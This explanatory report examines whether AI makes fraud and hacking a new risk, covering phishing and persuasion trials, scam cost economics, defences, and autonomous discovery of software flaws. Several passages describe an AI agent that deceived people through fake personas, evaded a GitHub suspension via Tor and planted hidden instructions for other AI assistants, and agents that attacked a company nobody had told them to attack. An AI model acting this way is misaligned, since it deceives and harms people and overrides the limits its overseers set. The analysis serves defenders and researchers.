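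The result for trust is firmer than the one for compliance. The compliance percentages correspond to ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with a human. Because every participant had both kinds of partner, the strength of the evidence depends on how much these two groups overlap. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who complied with a human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the AI and a puzzle for the humans, so some participants may have found one more useful.

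The trial also compared the AI with beginners. The human partners were people from the university with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, the desperate motivation that comes with forced labour. The AI's patience is a real advantage, since a human with other things to do can't easily match it, but the trial doesn't show that an AI can beat professional scammers.

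Professional scammers have not yet handed the whole job to AI. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, mostly trafficking survivors whom the syndicates had forced to work. All 34 they asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None reported a system that ran the entire trust-building stage alone, and senior specialists still took over to extract the money. The insiders named cost as the main obstacle, so this is not necessarily evidence that AI is worse at building trust. However, they described the final stage as too critical to delegate to a machine.

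### Debate champions and charity fundraisers

AI has beaten highly skilled humans at ordinary persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

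The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly recruited members of the public by 8.2. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments was credibly more persuasive than the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

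In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's lead was smaller in the share of people who gave anything, at six percentage points. That share is the closer comparison for frauds where the victim either complies or doesn't, such as handing over a password.

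But even the six points may not carry over to fraud, because the AI's lead depended on writing more, and faster, than a person can. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An agent posing as a busy finance manager has to keep to the same limits, because no human answers a message with 300 words in under a second. The agent in Gressel's trial wrote 10 to 30 words at a time and waited before sending them, so its success didn't come from the volume of argument that beat the debaters.

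Fraud also presents a different obstacle. Someone deciding whether to support a policy weighs the reasons for it, whereas the help-desk technician mostly needs to know whether the caller is really the manager. He needs no further argument if he believes the caller, and he can ring the manager back if he has doubts. An eloquent caller may talk him out of checking, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that. Their participants had little reason to be on guard, because they had volunteered for a conversation, and the fourth group had a small windfall to spend on a well-known charity.

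The researchers also found that participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was only 0.05). An AI that invents plausible facts to defraud someone may therefore arouse little extra suspicion. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for fraud than for political campaigns, because a thief needs the victim to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through.

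### From a click to a theft

Phishing trials usually end when someone clicks the link, but a click does not give the attacker a password or any money. The victim may close the page, or a bank may stop the payment. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

For their economic model, Heiding and colleagues needed the probability that a click leads to a payoff. They found no credible estimate, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. On those assumptions, a 54% click rate means that between 0.3% and 4.3% of emails succeed. That range is wide enough to hide a large difference between AI and human attackers. Two emails could attract the same number of clicks while one leaves readers much more willing to type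 in a password.

Researchers have good reasons not to measure this directly. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious AI-written emails seemed, because testing the emails on their intended targets would have raised serious ethical problems. Gressel and colleagues used a harmless app for the same reason. Installing an app on a new friend's advice shows some trust, but it takes much less trust than sending that friend one's savings.

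Consent also affects the results. People who know they are in a study about emails may be unusually careful, but participants in the 2024 phishing trial expected targeted marketing emails, so a link about research opportunities may have looked like part of what they had signed up for. Gressel's participants were told to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial could not show whether the AI would have kept the attention of people free to ignore it. These problems make the absolute rates unreliable as forecasts, but they affect comparisons within a trial less, because the AI and the humans faced people who had agreed to the same conditions.

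The choice of AI models and people to compare may be a bigger problem. None of these phishing and trust-building trials used a model as recent as Mythos 5 or compared AI with practising fraudsters, so they probably underestimate both current AI and human attackers. These errors bias the comparison in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

The experiments also gave the AI much less freedom than the agent in the AISI incident had. In Gressel's trial, the researchers supplied the target, the false identity and the plan for each day, whereas the Mythos 5 agent came up with its own. An ethics board seems unlikely to approve a controlled trial that gives an agent that freedom for months without the knowledge of the people it deceives. So most evidence on such attacks will probably have to come from incidents, which rarely include a human attacker working on the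 same target for comparison.

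## Does cheaper and more frequent deception amount to a new risk?

An agent can do more harm than a human without being better at deception, if each attempt costs less. An attack is profitable on average only when the chance of success, *p*, times the value gained, *V*, exceeds the cost, *c*, so a target must be worth more than *c* / *p*. Suppose, for example, that one tailored approach in fifty works (*p* = 2%). If each takes $15 of a person's time, the target must be worth more than $750. If an agent does the same work for $0.10, the minimum falls to $5. A student with $200 in the bank would then be profitable for the agent to attack, but not for the human.

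Greater persuasiveness could not have had the same effect. Doubling *p* while the cost stays at $15 only halves the limit, to $375, and even a con artist who always succeeded would lose money on any victim who yielded less than $15.

### Why attackers left most people alone

Most internet users ignore most security advice and come to little harm. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that this is because attackers have costs too. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he points out that when there were two billion internet users, even two million criminals would have had a thousand users each, too many to give everyone individual attention.

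Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* defines an attack as scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. If *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people, then *C*(2*N*) is far less than 2 × *C*(*N*). Spam and computer worms meet this condition. Spear phishing does not, because somebody has to research each target, and neither do a skilled social engineer's phone calls. The cost of both rises in proportion to *N*. Attackers therefore had to choose between reaching millions with a crude message that defenders and rival criminals would soon notice and deceiving a few people carefully and quietly. According to the paper, attackers who chose the second course had to pick victims whose value was above average and visible from outside.

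Under a strict reading of this definition, an agent's tailored deception is still not scalable, because doubling the number of targets doubles the computing required. But the definition covers only how cost grows, and at a few cents per person an attacker can afford to add many more targets.

Making an attack cheaper doesn't always make it worthwhile, though. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) consider people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a program could discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, an attacker gets into one account for every million people he investigates.

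We can estimate the cost of that investigation from the 2024 phishing trial. Heiding and colleagues needed about 23 minutes to research one person by hand, so a million people would take about 390,000 hours, or about $2.1 million at the average Russian wage they use. Their AI tool researched a person and wrote the email for about four cents, or $40,000 for a million people. That is 98% less, but the attack still loses money unless the one account holds more than $40,000. Agents make many more targets profitable, but searching for a sufficiently rare weakness still costs more than it earns.

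### Why the scammer mentions Nigeria

In one familiar fraud, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for fees to release it. On one website that catalogued such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that mentioning Nigeria is a sensible choice for scammers, even though the name had become almost a synonym for this scam.

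He argues that sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply starts a long correspondence that somebody has to conduct by hand. The scammer wastes the most time on people who write back for weeks and then realise that it is a fraud. An absurd story puts nearly all of them off at the start. The few who still answer are unusually likely to pay, so the scammer spends his time on them. A more believable email would attract more replies and more eventual victims, but it would leave the scammer with less profit.

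Herley puts this in general terms. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay in the end, *C* the cost of pursuing one person and *G* the net gain from a victim. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

He guesses that one person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for the Nigerian story. At $20 per correspondence, a figure he uses in another example, a scammer who pursued everyone would need to take about $200,000 from each victim to break even. At $0.10, the scammer would need about $1,000.

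An agent that handles the replies therefore changes which email is most profitable for the scammer. In the following invented example, the scammer sends a million emails for free and each victim pays $500.

| | Absurd story | Believable story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 5,000 |
| People who eventually pay | 10 | 25 |
| Profit at $20 per correspondence | $3,000 | −$87,500 |
| Profit at $0.10 per correspondence | $4,990 | $12,000 |

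With human labour, the believable story would ruin the scammer. It becomes the better choice once a correspondence costs less than about $1.53. The number of victims then rises from 10 to 25, although the share of correspondents who pay falls from 10% to 0.5%. Measuring only the success rate per conversation would make the agent look much less effective than a human scammer, even though it did two and a half times the harm.

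Herley infers the scammers' reasoning from their emails and from the economics, not from what scammers told him. Some of the pattern may have another explanation, because people who submit scam emails to a catalogue probably recognise the Nigerian ones most easily. Even if Herley is wrong about Nigeria, cheaper replies have the same effect whenever conversations are the main expense and most of them earn nothing.

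Cheap attempts also reduce an attacker's risk of going broke. Herley imagines an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. That attacker has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim, even if the scheme would be profitable in the long run. At $0.10 per attempt, the same money pays for 100,000 attempts, which would yield about 100 victims.

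The attacker can also learn from those victims. According to Herley, attackers who hunt for rare victims need to know what a likely victim looks like, but can learn this only by finding many of them. An attacker who can tolerate 100,000 failures can collect those examples. The tool in the 2024 trial already had a function that recorded who clicked and used the results to adjust later emails, though the trial did not measure whether it helped.

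The agent does not have to complete the fraud itself. In the scam compounds described earlier, senior specialists took over when it was time to extract the money. An agent could hold all 5,000 conversations and pass the most promising few to a person. The scammer would then no longer need the absurd story to sort his targets, so his first line would not have to reveal the scam.

### Costs that remain

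After deceiving somebody, an attacker still has to keep the money. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive a stolen payment and forward it in an irreversible form, often without understanding what they are doing. Herley writes that a mule is good for one or two transactions before payments start to bounce. He thinks the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits the theft of money from bank accounts. He adds that this would explain why stolen bank logins reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts.

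If an attacker pays *m* to cash out each success, the attack breaks even on a target worth *m* + *c* / *p*. With *m* at $50 and the other figures as before, using an agent lowers the break-even value from $800 to $55, rather than from $750 to $5. The drop is still large, but attacking a person with $30 to lose remains unprofitable.

Agents might reduce this cost too. Recruiting a mule is a kind of social engineering, and a fraudster who persuades the victim to send cryptocurrency doesn't need a mule. A fixed supply of mules would be a harder limit. If a gang can launder only 100 payments a month, it can collect on at most 100 of a thousand successful deceptions, so its best use of agents is to find the 100 richest victims.

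Delivering the messages also costs money. Heiding and colleagues found that mail filters tend to block a web domain after about 100 emails, and that a new domain costs about $1, which adds about a cent per email. Accounts on messaging services may cost more, particularly if each one requires a working phone number. These costs have a large effect because the attacker also pays them for failed attempts. At a 2% success rate, a $1 charge on every attempt deters an attacker as much as a $50 charge on every success.

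The number of victims is also limited. If a hundred criminals discover the same easy target, they share what one of them could have taken alone. *Small World*, a paper on collisions between attackers, finds that several attackers together always extract less than a single attacker would, and that the shortfall grows as victims become rarer. So if every criminal gets an agent, the average criminal may gain little, though victims lose the same savings whichever criminal reaches them first.

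People have limited attention, so sending more deceptive messages can make each one less likely to succeed. Someone who might accept one flattering invitation a month will probably stop reading them if thirty arrive every day. The number of attempts (*N*) and the success rate (*p*) are therefore not independent in the formula for annual harm, *N* × *p* × *L*. If ten times as many messages made each one a tenth as likely to succeed, fraud losses would not change, but people would still be worse off because they would ignore genuine messages from strangers. The experiments sent each person only a handful of messages, so it is hard to say how far *p* would fall.

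### What one phishing trial implies about cost

The best available estimates of *c* come from the 2024 phishing trial. Researching and writing a tailored email by hand took about 34 minutes, though Heiding and colleagues timed this for only four targets. When AI did the work and a person checked and corrected it, each email took under three minutes.

Their economic model assumes that a success earns $136 on average, an industry figure, and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, the middle of their three estimates. They count 30 minutes of work per email for the human expert, and for the AI one minute of supervision, five cents for computing and a domain. The table below calculates *c* / *p* from these figures at a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. The middle row corrects the first.

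| Method | Cost per recipient | Least valuable target worth attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 30 minutes for each recipient | $2.75 | $216 |
| Expert, 30 minutes for one email to 24 people | $0.12 | $10 |
| AI | $0.14 | $11 |

The first and last rows support the cost argument. With a payoff of $136, the expert loses money and the AI makes a profit. Their click rates were nearly identical, so almost all of the difference comes from the cost of labour.

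However, the experts wrote only one email for their whole group. If we divide their half-hour among the 24 recipients, the AI's advantage disappears. Heiding and colleagues' claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on counting the full half-hour for every recipient. The same method makes ordinary spam look unprofitable, because it counts 15 minutes of work for each recipient of a message that a spammer would write once.

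They can reasonably reply that an invitation to join a research project suits students, but one email can't suit a large and varied population. Agents save very little money unless messages need tailoring.

In the large university trial, AI personalisation raised the click rate from 3.9% for generic phishing to 10.0%. At Heiding's prices, it would add about four cents per email, or roughly 66 cents per extra click. On his assumptions a click is worth $3.20, so someone sending generic phishing would profit by switching. This estimate combines figures from two trials with different AI models, and the $3.20 does not account for cashing out, but the gap is large enough that moderate errors would not change the result. The estimate suggests that cheap tailoring matters most as an upgrade for people who already send phishing in bulk.

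Heiding and colleagues put the time they spent developing their tool at 260 hours, worth about $16,000. They calculate that an attacker would have to target 10,213 people to recover that cost, or 54,123 at their lowest conversion rate. An individual criminal might hesitate to spend that much, but a seller who rents the tool to others can spread the cost across customers.

### What criminals have been seen to do

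Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how attackers used Google's Gemini models and other AI tools in the last quarter of 2025. APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to draw a response. It also used Gemini to find official email addresses and to translate. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as corporate recruiters, researched defence companies, their technical jobs and their salaries. Another group looked for email addresses and login details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all the accounts it had asked about.

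This labour used to make careful deception expensive. Google's researchers also describe "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation with the target before the attacker sends the malicious file. So attackers are using AI to lower *c*.

The same evidence can't show whether attackers have begun to target people who were previously not worth the effort. Most of the cases involve governments looking for secrets, and spies were always willing to spend hours on a target such as a defence engineer. Google had seen no breakthrough that changed the threat landscape. It found a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents, but no evidence that attackers were using such agents. These findings are from February 2026, five months before the AISI incident, and Google has a much better view of its own services than of models that criminals run on their own machines.

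Phishing reports to the FBI don't show whether AI has widened the set of victims. According to Heiding and colleagues, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 115,000 such reports in 2019 and about 300,000 in 2023. (They call this a rise of over 200%, but these figures give about 160%.) ChatGPT became popular only at the start of 2023, so three of the four years of growth came before most criminals could have used it, and we can't tell from the two endpoints what happened in the fourth.

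Later and larger complaint totals would have the same weakness. A complaint records that somebody noticed a fraud and reported it. The victim rarely knows whether a person or a machine wrote the messages, and even if he knew it was a machine, the criminal might have written to him without one. Reports also rise when authorities make reporting easier, and might fall if deception became harder to notice.

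Total dollar losses are a particularly poor measure of the change that the cost model predicts. If agents defrauded 100,000 more people of $50 each, annual losses would rise by $5 million, as much as one company could lose by paying a single large false invoice. Herley also warns that widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses have been wrong by orders of magnitude.

Official totals don't distinguish between cheaper labour widening the pool of victims and agents only helping criminals pursue the same rich targets faster. A better test would sort frauds by the size of the loss and by whether the criminal tailored the approach. If the pool is widening, tailored frauds should become more common among people with little to lose, and the typical loss from a tailored fraud should fall. If criminals are only pursuing the same targets faster, the number of cases should rise but the typical loss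 shouldn't change much.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

More attacks of the same kind do not by themselves create a new kind of risk. If fraudsters sent the finance manager from the first section five false invoices a month instead of one, her company would have a larger version of a problem it already knew about.

Cheaper and more frequent deception becomes a new kind of risk in practice when an assumption that used to protect people stops being true, such as the assumption that nobody will bother to target them. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* recommended that ordinary users look for attacks they can safely ignore among those that don't scale. This was good advice when each attempt took half an hour of somebody's work, but at five cents an attempt it is bad advice for anyone with a few hundred dollars and a public profile, unless the cost of cashing out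 still protects them.

Another assumption is that large attacks are repetitive. If a criminal sends the same message to all fifty employees of a firm, a filter or warning that stops one copy will probably stop the rest. An agent can write fifty different messages, each with its own supposed sender and subject. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and that one success is enough to get in. If all fifty attempts succeed or fail together, the attacker's chance of getting in is 2%. If they are independent, it is 64%. The real chance would be somewhere between, since one model's messages are likely to resemble each other. Human attackers could always write such varied messages, but a firm of fifty people with little to steal did not justify the work.

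By this standard, claim A is about right for rich and prominent targets. Criminals and spies already had reason to study them one at a time, and an agent mainly saves the attacker some work. The claim is wrong for people no human would have bothered to deceive individually, because their risk from human attackers was close to zero. The trial figures make it likely that attacks on these people are now affordable, at least where victims can be persuaded to send the money themselves. The evidence that criminals are already carrying out such attacks in large numbers is much weaker.

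## Do defences built against human con artists still work?

The risk is less new if the defences that stop human con artists stop AI agents equally well. Many do, as long as they don't depend on anyone judging how convincing a message is. Training people to notice suspicious messages helps very little, but that was also true against human attackers. AI most weakens defences that rely on several accounts belonging to several people.

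### Training people to notice

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. In 2023, the organisation sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months. After a click, four groups saw different kinds of training page and a control group saw only an error message.

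The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

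On average across the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of the untrained group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked. At those rates, if an attacker emails all fifty employees of a firm and each decides independently, training lowers the chance of at least one click from 99.9% to 99.8%.

The effect is small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests, though this may only be because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation, since people who finished a static page did no better afterwards, but they leave the question open.

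Other large studies also cast doubt on anti-phishing training. Ho and colleagues summarise a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 employees, in which people who received training clicked more often than people who did not. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a smaller follow-up, found a slight benefit from training, but an email that merely warned of consequences worked as well. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated the test with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and concluded that training does not work.

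Training may even backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 fake phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. It estimates that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next fake email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that a click had no bad consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the page explained how emotions and mental shortcuts mislead people, or urged them to report suspicious emails.

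*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for training. The study followed about 1,300 employees at 20 companies where anyone who failed a test had to complete a lesson before returning to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. However, the study compared these companies with their own results in January, not with untrained employees. Success rates for individual emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so sending emails that were easier to spot in later months could have produced much of the improvement.

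Fluent, personalised messages remove some of the signs that training teaches people to look for. The training module in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) lists nine of these signs. An agent can easily avoid generic greetings, a lack of personal detail and bad grammar, and it can also leave out threats and urgency. It has more trouble hiding a strange link or a sender's address that doesn't match the message. In the 2024 phishing trial, personalisation was a reason for trust in about 40% of the survey responses from people who received AI-written emails, compared with about 20% for the human experts' email. The sender's address was the most common reason for suspicion.

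Still, training never gave much protection, so AI can't take much away. The San Diego emails were templates from a security company's library, and one of them fooled nearly a third of its recipients without any AI.

AI does more damage to a related defence, employee reporting. Ho and colleagues note that a few employees usually report a mass phishing email quickly, so security staff can warn the rest, but these warnings help less when an agent varies the messages.

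### Letting an AI judge the message

Software can look for deception too. Heiding and colleagues asked language models how suspicious 381 emails were, 363 of them phishing and 18 legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, catching 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagging none of the legitimate ones. Judging by the percentages, all ten emails it missed were ordinary phishing from online databases, a category in which it caught only 81%. It caught every email written by an AI or by human experts, although only nine came from the experts. On this evidence, a filter works equally well against phishing by AI and by human experts, as Kapoor and colleagues argued in the debate over marginal risk.

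But 18 legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine emails would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18. In practice, even a tiny error rate is a problem. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at its gateway. If nearly all the rest are genuine, a second filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would hold up about 15,000 real emails a month, some of them presumably about patients.

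The phishing emails were also unusually alike, because AI models wrote 301 of the 363 using the researchers' own prompt template. The test is therefore a poor guide to how the filter would do against other attackers. An attacker can also keep rewriting an email until a filter accepts it, as the researchers did with their control email. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, but that clue disappears when the email comes from a stolen mailbox, as Emotet's did.

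### Checks that ignore how convincing the message is

Suppose an attacker emails the finance manager a link to a perfect copy of her company's sign-in page. A password doesn't protect her, because she may type it into the copy. Nor does a six-digit code from her phone, since the attacker can enter it on the real site seconds later. A security key, a small device that plugs into the computer, avoids this problem:

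1. When the manager registers the device with her company's site, it creates two linked cryptographic keys for that site alone. The private key stays in the device and the site receives the public one.
2. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number.
3. Her browser passes the number to the device, together with the address of the site she is actually visiting.
4. If the device holds a private key for that address, it signs the number.
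5. The real site checks the signature with the public key.

The copy has a different address, so the device has no key for it and produces no signature. Even if the manager is completely fooled, they have nothing to give the attacker, whether a person or an agent wrote the email.

Ho and colleagues think an organisation with a limited budget will probably gain more from measures like this than from training, though they warn of practical difficulties. They also mention password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These are weaker, because a user who trusts the fake page can still copy the password by hand.

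Security keys protect the sign-in page but not the ways around it. Companies need some way to restore access for people who lose their keys, so the help-desk caller from the first section can claim to have lost his. If the technician registers a new one for him, he has a working key. If the site accepts a text-message code as a fallback, he can ask the manager for that instead. A key also doesn't stop the manager from paying a false invoice while properly signed in.

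A company can require confirmation through a separate channel for payments and account recovery. Calling the manager back, for example, would have stopped the help-desk caller. A cloned voice doesn't help the attacker, because the call reaches the real manager, who says she never asked for a new password. The check fails if the technician uses a number the caller gave him, or if the attacker has already changed the directory or taken over the manager's phone number. SC Media's *The artificial adversary and the erosion of trust*, a commentary by a security practitioner, recommends independent checks for payments, credential resets and software supply-chain changes, so that it no longer matters "whether a voice sounds real".

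A caller who can't pass the check will try to talk the technician into skipping it, for example by saying that a board meeting starts in ten minutes. An agent can make the same plea to hundreds of technicians until one gives in. The check is safer if nobody can waive it. For instance, payment software can block a transfer until a second employee has signed in and approved it.

When a payment needs two approvals, an attacker has to deceive two people. If each would approve a false invoice one time in ten and they decide independently, both would approve it one time in a hundred. But if the second person approves whatever the first one did, the second approval adds no protection.

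The same rule can protect code, but many open-source projects have only one active maintainer, an overworked volunteer. Finding a second is also risky. At XZ Utils, the emails urging Lasse Collin to appoint another maintainer were part of the attack, and the helper who gained his trust was the attacker.

### When several voices belong to one attacker

Online shops and software projects often treat agreement among reviewers as evidence that a product or piece of code can be trusted. Suppose an honest reviewer overlooks hidden malware one time in five. Five reviewers who check independently will all overlook it about once in 3,000 cases. But if one attacker controls all five accounts, they will approve the malware every time, so their agreement is no evidence that the code is safe.

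Even one extra voice can have an effect. According to Reuters (2026), the Mythos 5 agent's second account posed as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany. Demir began to doubt himself when this account backed up the first. This is one person's recollection, but the attack came closer to working than one might expect, given that he was right and had the code in front of him.

A believable false person needs a history and a consistent way of writing, and anyone running twenty of them has to remember what each has said. That work limited how many seemingly independent people an attacker could fake. An agent can keep a separate record for each persona and answer as any of them within minutes. Saving this work doesn't help an attacker get past a security key, but it does undermine apparent consensus as a defence, because that defence relied on false people being hard to maintain. AI therefore weakens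 it more than the other defences.

Checking account age works better, because an agent can't make a new account older. A rule against trusting accounts less than a month old would have excluded the ones the Mythos 5 agent created during its 34.5-hour attack. It would not stop an attacker as patient as the XZ operator. Such an attacker could open a thousand accounts today and have agents make small, useful contributions from each for a year.

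Platforms can remove false accounts, but this may not be enough. GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts after it created several malicious repositories. SC Media reports that the agent appealed and used Tor and other proxy services to set up sock puppets. Requiring a phone number or an identity document would make false accounts more expensive, but it would also exclude honest contributors who want to stay anonymous.

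Examining the code is safer than counting the people who praise it. When Demir ran the code in an isolated environment, the result didn't depend on how many accounts, real or fake, disagreed with him. Such a test can still miss malware that stays inactive until it reaches its intended target.

### Was ordinary security practice enough?

In its lessons from the incident, AISI called standard cyber hygiene "the most effective response", but also admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

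The first statement is good advice for a company. AISI recommends making security a board-level responsibility, requiring suppliers to meet the government's Cyber Essentials standard and taking care with outside code. Together with security keys and mandatory second approvals, these measures would stop many attacks by agents for the same reasons they stop attacks by people. But a hobby programmer has no board or suppliers, and often no colleague to approve a change.

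The second statement describes the incident better. Nobody had assigned Demir to review the code. According to Reuters, more than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, and he was looking for projects that might improve his CV. The maintainer might have rejected the malicious change without his warning, but we can't know that. It would be unwise to rely on a volunteer like him next time.

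Justin Beals, chief executive of the compliance firm Strike Graph, told SC Media that projects should formalise their checks on every code contribution, whoever sends it. Volunteers can't do all of this by hand, but software could run each change in an isolated environment and have an AI model review it, much as Demir used Claude. The reviewing model would need protection from hidden instructions like those the agent had planted for other people's AI assistants.

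Until such checks are common, the risk depends heavily on the target. Against a company with compulsory checks, an agent faces much the same barriers as a human con artist. Volunteers and private individuals mostly have to rely on their own judgement, and cheap agents have made them worth attacking.

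## Can AI systems find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities on their own?

Yes, although the evidence is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. AI agents find unknown flaws in real software without human help, and about nine in ten of the best systems' reports are correct. They write working exploits less reliably. In May 2026, the strongest model in one large benchmark wrote them for only 17% of the flaws. During an OpenAI test in July 2026, agents also used zero-days against a real company that nobody had told them to attack.

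### From a suspicion to a break-in

Suppose an attacker wants to get into the mail server from the first section without deceiving anyone. The work has up to five stages:

1. Find a suspected flaw by reading or testing the server's software.
2. Prove that the flaw is real by triggering it.
3. Write an exploit for it.
4. Chain several flaws together if the software's other defences block the first exploit.
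5. Use the result on the company's actual server, which may differ from the attacker's test copy and whose owners may notice.

Many flaws are no use to an attacker. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which shows that a flaw exists, from a proof of exploitability, which shows that an attacker gains something from it, such as access to a file. A program may crash only for a tester who already has special privileges, or another defence may block the attack. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how many an attacker could use.

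### The working loop

A chatbot gives one answer to one prompt, but an agent works in a loop. As Nie, Guo and colleagues explain in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), it observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and considers the result before choosing the next one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic applied this loop to Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026:

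1. The model ranks each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Separate copies of the model start on the most promising files, each on an isolated machine with the program and its source code.
3. Each copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, runs the program to test it, reads the result and tries again.
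4. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration.
5. Another copy checks whether the reported flaw is real and important.

People chose the software and built this set-up, but for almost all the flaws their only other contribution was an opening paragraph asking the model to find a vulnerability.

Programmers had long before automated some of this work with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. But a fuzzer can easily miss a flaw that appears only under an unlikely combination of conditions. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw of this kind in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One step in the network code looked unreachable because it required a single number to be below one limit and above a higher one. The model found that extreme values make the computer's arithmetic wrap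 around, so both tests pass. An attacker could use this to crash a machine remotely, but not to take it over.

Most of these searches fail. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and the runs produced several dozen findings besides this flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### Rating autonomy and correctness

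Companies use phrases like "found by AI" for anything from a chatbot's hint to a search that nobody supervised. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey with evidence up to 7 November 2026, make such claims comparable. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for this kind of survey.) They rate autonomy by how much of the task remains for a human, much as engineers rate self-driving cars:

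| Level | What the AI does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | Everything |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Planning the work |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Preparing each target and helping when the agent gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choosing the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | Nothing |

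A human may check the results afterwards without lowering the level. These checks determine a second rating, for correctness, based on the share of delivered results they confirm. At C0, most results are wrong, and the system gets no credit for its autonomy. At C1, most are right. At C2, they are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert rate. At C3, the system matches expert correctness on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

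The correctness rating does not account for the flaws a system misses, because nobody knows how many remain in real software. This omission matters more to a defender, who wants to find every serious flaw, than to an attacker, who may need only one.

For both finding flaws and proving them, the highest ratings on real software are:

| Who can use the system | Highest rating |
|---|---|
| Only its developer | A5, C1 |
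| Selected partners | A4, C3 |
| Anyone who signs up | A4, C2 |
| Anyone who downloads the model | A4, C2 |

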